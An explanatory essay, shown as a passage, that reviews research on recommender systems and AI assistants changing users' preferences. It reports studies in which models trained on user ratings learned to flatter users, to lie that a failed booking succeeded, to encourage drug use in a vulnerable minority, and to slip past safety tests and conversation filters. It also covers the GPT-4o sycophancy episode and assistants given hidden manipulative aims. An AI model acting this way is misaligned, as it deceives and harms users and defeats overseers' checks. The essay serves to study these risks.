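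The researchers built two simple tests. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a whole point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should maximize only its present reward and therefore defect. Cooperating fails the test. It corresponds to showing Joan a quarrel at 0.3, because the learner accepts less now for a better state later. The other test is a prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess about one number makes another easier to predict on the next round.

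Ordinary learners passed almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and makes small random changes to their learning rates. The rewards stayed the same and each learner was still myopic, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

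Suppose a company runs a hundred myopic feeds, each with a reader like Joan, and occasionally copies the feeds whose latest item earned the most. A few will have shown quarrels by chance. Their readers are now in C and click nine times in ten, so the company copies those feeds. The company has then selected feeds for the effects of their earlier choices, even though no feed planned ahead.

That explanation requires an interval longer than one step, but the incentive also appeared when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was also picking up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to be benefiting from that earlier cooperation. In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a neighbour. In the next round, the neighbour earns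 0.5 because it defects after having cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5 because it had already defected the round before. The outer loop then copies the neighbour over the original defector, and the cycle repeats without defection spreading any further.

Two further experiments separated these explanations. With a different outer loop, which added up rewards over the whole interval, the learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard method, was run with no outer loop and came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This required a particular starting set-up, but it shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

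They tried context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives something up to reach a better state, the next learner gets the benefit, much as Joan's first feed might lose her to a rival. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

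Context swapping failed in a more elaborate model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article at the top increases that user type's interest in the topic, and users come back more often when the top article interests them. The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained with the outer loop with 20 trained without it. Those trained with it made accurate predictions sooner, but their users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type. Context swapping had no significant effect on this drift. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit the news model because the copies of the site diverge, and a recommender that fits one audience may not fit the next.

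Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the news model. They found that a change in training can increase the drift while the performance measure stays the same. This held only for fairly good recommenders; below 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused less drift than the others. The experiments can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. But a company is running its own outer loop if it tests several versions of a myopic feed and keeps the one whose users are most active a month later.

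### Russell's argument about predictability

The best-known argument that feeds benefit from changing people comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Ashton and Franklin summarise it in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), a recommender's job is to predict what its users will do, and it can do that better by making them more predictable. In state N, Joan is as likely to click on a varied item as not, whereas in state C, a feed that predicts she will click on a quarrel will be right nine times in ten.

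Making people more predictable doesn't necessarily make them click more. If Joan stopped clicking altogether, she would be perfectly predictable but useless to a feed that maximises clicks. A system scored on the accuracy of its predictions, like Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, could do as well with people who reliably ignore things as with people who reliably click. Everitt and colleagues suggest that predictability could still help a feed get clicks, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. A feed might therefore raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

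The main objection is that Russell inferred this effect from the objective and did not measure it. The inference holds only if feeds can shift people's preferences, the shifted people are more predictable, and training has led the system to exploit this. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, counting only the next click, and such systems get no reward for changing people unless something like an outer loop supplies one. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the degree to which undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". Researchers have since run experiments on real users. Ashton and Franklin say that simulations have shown the effect, but in a simulation the programmer decides how people change.

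### Drift without any incentive

One of the simulations Ashton and Franklin cite also shows that people's interests can become extreme even when nothing rewards the system for changing them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues represent a user's interest in each item as a number. She is more likely to click on an item when its number is higher. Clicking on the item raises the number a little, and ignoring it lowers the number by the same amount.

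Suppose Joan's interest in quarrels is 1, so in this model she clicks 73% of the time. Each time she is shown a quarrel, her interest rises by 0.01 if she clicks and falls by 0.01 if she doesn't. Because she clicks more often than not, her interest tends to rise, and after roughly 190 showings she clicks 90% of the time, as in state C. If she had started at −1, she would have drifted towards never clicking at the same speed.

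Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens under mild conditions. Suppose a person's interest in an item always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. If the system keeps showing her the item forever, her interest will eventually pass any limit. If her interest also changes by a bounded amount at each step, and drifts outwards at a steady average rate once it is far enough from the middle, it heads to one extreme and stays there.

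The researchers then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 steps. One, the "oracle", is given the user's exact current interests and shows her favourites. Another, the "optimal oracle", picks the items in which her interest grows fastest, which also maximises her clicks in the long run. Two learn from clicks while exploring, and the last picks at random. The optimal oracle caused the fastest drift by far, as Russell's argument would predict. But the ordinary oracle came second, even though it only showed the user what she already liked and took no account of how that would change her. The two learning systems caused slower drift. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both what it showed and what the user liked best to about five items.

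Even random recommendations pushed interests to extremes, though much more slowly. Carroll and colleagues propose using random items as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender, but if people respond as they do in this model, random items change them too.

Making the oracle less accurate by adding a little random noise to its choices sped up the drift, because it happened to pick items that shifted interests faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Adding new items to the pool worked better, since the system didn't have to keep showing the same ones. The random recommender and the more exploratory of the two learning systems stopped the drift, or nearly stopped it, even when the pool's growth was slowing. The other learning system needed steady growth to do so, and both oracles kept driving interests to extremes however fast the pool grew.

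Jiang and colleagues' model treats items as independent of one another, so Joan's growing taste for quarrels doesn't reduce her interest in gardening. The researchers could also read her interests directly from the program, which nobody can do with a real user. They note that any study of real feeds would need a good proxy for what people want.

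## Do recommender systems change what people want?

In simulations, recommender systems have learned to get more clicks by changing people's preferences. One large experiment with real users found that X's feed changed some political opinions, while several others found little or no effect. None of these experiments was designed to test whether a feed changes people because the change raises its score.

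### Polarising a simulated reader

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation of political news recommendation. The recommender shows a reader 30 articles, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source to maximize total clicks. Each reader has a click probability for each source. The "strong left" reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one.

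The researchers added one rule for how readers change. When a reader sees an article from the opposing side, he becomes more likely to click on articles from his own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based the rule on Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

Under this rule, the recommender can get more clicks by annoying the reader at first. If it showed the strong-left reader 30 left-wing articles, it could expect 12 clicks. If it showed him eight right-wing articles first, it could expect only 0.8 clicks from those, so it would need more than 11.2 from the remaining 22 articles. It would therefore get more clicks overall if the right-wing articles raised his chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 51%.

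The recommender only counts how many articles it has shown the reader from each source and how many of them he clicked on. It has no direct access to his preferences and no information about the rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with a basic form of Q-learning, which is guaranteed to find the best policy if trained for long enough. With left-wing readers, the recommender began with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of reader it had. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, and mostly left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The rule has no effect on centrists, and the recommender gave them what they already liked. It followed the same three stages with readers who had not been part of its training.

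Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits it if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where articles had no effect on what readers want. A recommender in that world would seem to have no reason to use a quarter of the session to show people articles they rarely click on.

A much simpler policy did about as well. It chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one would have earned similar rewards. The similar rewards also mean that a company in this simulated world could give up tampering without losing much reward. The simpler policy still polarises readers somewhat, since about three of its ten random articles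 come from the opposing side.

### When clicks don't reward polarisation

A master's thesis by Sparr (2022), *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gives simulated readers more complicated reactions. Each reader's political belief is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). An article close to a reader's belief moves that belief towards the article's position, and a distant article moves it further away. Readers who keep seeing articles they don't click on may leave the platform.

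Sparr tested whether someone could deliberately manipulate readers. One recommender earned points only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, another only for clicks on articles near the centre, and a third for any click. Sparr compared them with random choice and with a simple rule that tried a mixture of articles and then repeated whichever type got the most clicks. Each recommender served the same 1,000 simulated readers for up to 500 articles.

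| Recommender | Share of articles clicked | Share of readers who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Points for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Points for extreme articles only | 59% | 18% |
| Points for moderate articles only | 51% | 23% |

The recommender that earned points for extreme articles moved most readers to one end of the scale or the other. It first showed left-leaning and right-leaning readers articles close to their views. In Sparr's model, clicking makes readers more engaged and therefore easier to influence, and once they were easier to influence, the recommender switched to extreme articles. Close to half of the centrists left the platform.

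The recommender rewarded for any click changed readers much less. It gathered them around two moderate positions, near where left-wing and right-wing readers were already concentrated. The simple rule, which can't plan ahead, also moved readers into a few narrow ranges of belief.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also earned its reward from clicks of any kind, yet it learned to polarise people. The results probably differ because the two models generate clicks differently. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a polarised reader clicks more often on her favourite source. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the reader's position and the article's, so a moderate with a moderate article clicks about as often as an extremist with an extreme one. The recommender therefore gains almost nothing by moving a moderate to an extreme, and she may leave along the way.

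Testing a learning algorithm on simulated readers can show whether it would find a way to score better by changing people, if one existed. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender found one from click counts alone, so a company wouldn't have to intend the change or even know that people's tastes could change. But a simulation can't establish that real people would respond this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their polarisation rule as greatly simplified. Sparr had no real user data and says the thesis doesn't show that such manipulation is happening now.

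### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can check whether a feed gives people what they already want before studying whether it changes what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

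The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. People rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. In internal tests at Twitter, the same kind of ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

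Twitter users didn't prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking selected for them, so years of that ranking evidently hadn't made them want whatever it selected. A smaller change can't be ruled out, because nobody had asked the same people what they wanted before they joined.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore leave people with a narrower range of views than one that follows engagement.

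### Seven weeks on X

To test whether a feed changes people, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts a person follows. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

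Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. On an index that combined policy priorities with views on current events, those who switched ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than people who stayed on the chronological feed, enough to take someone from the middle of a typical distribution to about the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

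Not all of this counts as a change in preferences. Someone may come to oppose the Trump investigations because he has new beliefs about how prosecutors behaved, while still wanting the same things from a legal system. The survey's clearest measure of preferences was how people ranked policy areas. Those who switched the algorithm on gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, crime and inflation, a small but real shift of 0.11 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the overall effect on opinions, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

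Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, and people who had switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. They would still receive posts from those accounts if they returned to the chronological feed. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could examine, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen about 60% more conservative posts on a chronological feed than people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after several years may therefore still see many posts from accounts it led them to follow.

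But the people who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it deliberately, since the algorithmic feed was X's default. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for some traits, such as how much a person likes to be in control, which might affect both her choice of feed and her response to a new one.

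### Why other experiments found less

The best-known null result comes from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but according to Gauthier and colleagues, the change had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

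The direction of the switch explains this null result better than the trial's length does. The Meta study only turned the algorithm off, which had no effect on political opinions on X either. According to Milli and colleagues, the Meta researchers measured polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start, so at its longest the trial outlasted the one on X. Different platforms may also have different effects, and the X results depend partly on which posts X's algorithm favoured in 2023.

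Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested much shorter exposure in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some participants always got two recommendations from each side, while others got three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

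The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. But Liu and colleagues would expect about the same difference if people had picked from the two lists at random. Joan, too, would watch more celebrity quarrels if her feed offered fewer gardening videos, even if her tastes hadn't changed.

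The slanted lists barely changed political attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they shifted conservatives by 0.03 in one experiment and some moderates by 0.05, and most of the other comparisons showed no significant effect. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. Moderates' attitudes did shift depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, by two or three times the smallest effect of the lists that the researchers could have detected. The videos could therefore influence people, at least briefly, but changing the mix of recommendations made little difference. In the fourth experiment, participants didn't choose their videos. Some watched a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme ones, which didn't substantially change their attitudes either.

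Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. The session was also too short for the process that Gauthier and colleagues describe on X, where people build up a list of accounts that keeps supplying them with posts. But longer exposure alone may not be enough to change attitudes. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudging the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

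The results also depend on what researchers measure. On X, policy opinions moved in seven weeks, but party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these are harder to change over short periods. Researchers in another experiment did change hostility, using a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert argues that this helps to reconcile the mixed evidence, because adjusting the ideological balance of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns that the researchers measured short-term effects at the most heated stage of the campaign.

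Leaving a platform can have a political effect even when changing its feed doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. That fits their explanation of the results on X, since people who leave a platform stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow as well as those the algorithm adds.

### Did anyone become easier to satisfy?

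A feed that worked like euphoride would make people easier to satisfy. The experiments on Facebook, X and the imitation YouTube mostly measured politics, and people who move to the right or left don't necessarily become easier to satisfy. Someone who starts to worry about crime, for example, may become harder to satisfy.

Two of the measurements on X, engagement and wellbeing, are more relevant to the question. People who switched the algorithm on used X more than those who didn't, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure of engagement, but their wellbeing didn't change significantly. In this they differ from Ruth, who is delighted with the blocks in her toy room.

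People could easily have used X more because the algorithm showed them more of what they already found hard to ignore, so the extra engagement doesn't show that their tastes changed. The algorithm picks posts that attract more reactions. Posts in its feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people like Joan to different feeds for six months and then show them all the same posts. If people from the algorithmic feed enjoyed these posts more, they would have become easier to satisfy, at least with posts of that kind. The researchers would also need to ask about things the feed doesn't supply. Joan may like quarrels more and gardening as much as ever, or she may have stopped caring about her garden. Only losing interest in her garden would resemble what happened to Ruth, who forgot her work at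 the observatory.

Clicks alone wouldn't show whether a person's preferences had changed. Franklin and colleagues distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in preference, although they argue that behaviour often changes first and creates new preferences. Joan might click on more quarrels out of habit for a few months before she came to want them. Researchers who measured only her clicks would conclude too early that her preferences had changed, and a survey after 23 minutes would miss the change.

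### Does changing people pay?

Even if a feed made people easier to satisfy, that change could be a by-product. X's algorithm may promote conservative activists because their posts attract replies, and X may gain nothing from the resulting change in opinions. The algorithm may also reflect the owner's preferences, which Gauthier and colleagues say could affect the results. Their experiment doesn't show that people with more conservative opinions are more profitable for X, or that the algorithm would have behaved differently if opinions never changed.

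To judge whether a recommender system has an incentive to change what people want, researchers would have to know how far ahead it optimises. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. These are all reactions to the tweet on display, so the ranking doesn't appear to optimise for later engagement.

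But Milli and colleagues also say that platforms test ranking algorithms on users to find the ones that keep people coming back. Such tests can act as an outer loop, like the one that brought out hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners. Researchers therefore can't determine the horizon from the published formula alone. They would also need to know how long the tests run and which results platforms use to choose an algorithm.

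Outsiders seldom have that information. Liu and colleagues say that companies disclose little about how these systems work, apart from occasional technical publications. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without researchers noticing. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning in its recommender systems, but outsiders can't tell from that alone how much weight the company gives to future clicks.

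Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering suggests that an audit would have to compare a platform's actual recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. In a simulation, a programmer can make that comparison by deleting the rule that lets recommendations change users' preferences. A real company can't stop its users from changing, so it would have to estimate how they would have behaved with their old tastes, using records of what the system showed them and how they responded over time.

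## Do AI assistants change the people whose approval they are trained on?

In simulations, assistants trained on users' approval have learned to flatter them, lie to them and talk them into things. Real users sometimes reward flattery, and in one randomised trial people felt less lonely after two weeks without an assistant. But nobody has yet documented a deployed assistant changing what its users want because the change improved its ratings.

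### From approval to training

A developer can train an assistant directly on users' ratings, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. The developer can also use people's judgements of past replies to train a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a new reply. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

Developers often pay people to rate an assistant's replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why users' ratings are easier to exploit. An assistant usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. When the user rates the reply, the assistant can use everything she has told it to learn what pleases people like her.

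Suppose Joan shows an assistant a short story she has written. It calls the story brilliant, and she clicks thumbs-up. The assistant has won her approval without changing what she wants from a reader. Now suppose that after six months of such praise she can't bear criticism and has left her writing group. The assistant has changed her, and she gives its praise a thumbs-up more reliably than before.

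Training on one reply at a time gives the assistant no credit for that later thumbs-up, so the change in Joan is a by-product, like the changes a myopic feed causes. Training could reward the change if the developer scored months of use together, or kept whichever version had the most active users after a month.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

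OpenAI believes that the new signal from users' ratings and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its trial users' approval.

OpenAI's account describes an assistant that won immediate approval. People already liked hearing that they were right, and the update was fully live for only a few days, so it had little time to change what they wanted. In its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should count against flattery that people enjoy at first but later resent. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period could also reward an assistant for making people easier to please, just as it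 rewards a feed for giving Joan a taste for quarrels.

### What an assistant learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in almost every case, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four tasks.

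In the therapy task, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage them. In the political task, users' questions revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were. The users already had these desires and opinions, so the model could win their approval without changing them.

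In the booking task, the model tried to book something, such as a flight, using a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the user should travel at all, for instance because of the weather.

The advice task rewarded the model most directly for changing the user. In this task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the assistant's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. As with Joan's two-step feed, part of the reward came from changing the person. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

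It is also unrealistic for every therapy user to reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made most of them independent-minded people who rated sound advice highly. The rest were gullible or overdependent people who rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them to take drugs and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the minority from hints in the conversation, even when nothing in their description called them gullible. Treating the two groups differently earned the most reward because each group got the replies it rated highly.

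Real users differ in how they respond to flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing deliberately bad business ideas. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought the assistant's approval. An assistant trained on ratings from both groups could get higher ratings by being blunt with the first and flattering the second.

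### Safeguards that hid the problem or moved it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model still encouraged harm in the therapy task nearly as much as before. But it scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

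The standard tests were poor at detecting the harmful models even without the safety examples. These models often scored about the same as the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A test that averages over typical questions tends to miss behaviour that an assistant shows to only a few people.

The researchers then had another model review each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political tasks, the reviewer removed much of the bad behaviour from the data, but the assistant still learned it from borderline conversations that the reviewer had let through.

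In the booking task, the reviewer stopped the model from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk the user out of booking, which the reviewer was less likely to flag. Users who no longer want to travel also won't discover a problem at the airport, as they would if the model had lied about the booking. The humanoids did much the same to Claypool when they refused to rebuild his telescope and suggested that he play chess instead.

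When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so this doesn't establish that the model was trying to help the user. But someone checking the reasoning for signs of ill will would rarely have found any.

The same harms appeared in other small models, up to one with 27 billion parameters. When the researchers rewarded the model over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, it did not become much more harmful. They attributed this to unstable training, so it is still unclear whether rewarding an assistant over more steps would lead it to change people more.

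### Competing for an audience

A company that uses an assistant to write advertisements wants approval from the people who read them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who chose between two versions of each text, and training favoured the version most of them preferred. The more successful of the two training methods also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

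The table gives results for that method. The second column shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Trained version preferred | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
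| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. On the same task, Llama became more popular and spread less disinformation. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Still, falsehood rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

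The simulated people were fixed characters who chose between two messages, so the models could do better only by learning what the audience already responded to. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make an assistant more appealing to real customers, but El and Zou didn't follow up on how the pitches affected the participants.

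### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between the public and the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time of the study. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read and classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

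Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Transcripts seldom show what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. An assistant that confirms a user's belief that the government is stalking him has severe potential to distort his view of reality. A user hands over her value judgements when she tells the assistant that she trusts only its ethical guidance, and her actions when she lets it decide what to do across many areas of her life.

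Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers calculated that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the most common kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

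Users usually took an active part. In the conversations that distorted their view of reality, they typically asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion, then built on its answer. In the conversations about values, they asked for verdicts on partners and relatives and rarely disputed them. Some users had the assistant supply the exact wording of their messages to a partner.

In a few conversations, the transcript showed that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent a message drafted by the assistant and immediately regretted it, and one cluster of such conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation that week in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted, the harm closest to a preference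 shift. But their method could detect such a distortion only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted over months would probably not notice.

### Whether users and training reward it

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users may have liked these conversations for other reasons, since nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

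Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore warn a developer about harm that users notice, but not about harm they mistake for help, such as coming to believe in a conspiracy theory.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. The researchers can't say how much of the rise, if any, came from new versions of Claude.

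If users like these conversations, training on their preferences might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 synthetic prompts, chosen as likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and another model classified them. For example, if a user asked for a moral verdict, a reply counted as disempowering when it gave one directly instead of declining or asking about the user's own values. A preference model of the kind used to train Claude then selected the highest-scoring reply from sets of these replies of different sizes.

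The share of disempowering replies among the preference model's choices barely changed when it had more replies to choose from. If the model had favoured such replies, that share would have risen. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which people enjoy deferring to an assistant, the preference model learns this preference, and training pushes the assistant to take over more of their decisions.

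The preference model didn't strongly disfavor such replies either, so training with it would leave them about as common. It had learned to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, and training on raw thumbs-up ratings might have made such replies more common. The researchers found their classifier inconsistent, and its standard was strict, since a good friend often answers a moral question directly. The test also scored each reply on its own, so it couldn't show whether training would reward an assistant for changing someone over time.

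### Conversations with a hidden aim

A company can instruct an assistant to work against its user, even without training it on ratings. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested how such instructions affect people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

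Some participants used an assistant with no hidden aim. For others, the researchers had secretly told the assistant to pursue either a harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, or a benign one. In three of the six conditions, they also gave the assistant a profile of the participant.

Four existing methods for detecting manipulation failed to identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better. Their predictions correlated with the actual change at about 0.3 to 0.5, which would account for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. A developer who removes manipulative-looking conversations from the training data, as Williams and colleagues did, could therefore keep many that change people and discard many that don't.

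The study measured beliefs, which are easier to change in ten minutes than desires are. A lonely participant might rate how strongly she agrees that AI can provide emotional support, then talk to an assistant instructed to increase her dependence on it. If she agrees more strongly afterwards, she may seek more of its company, or she may think better of AI but still call her sister for support.

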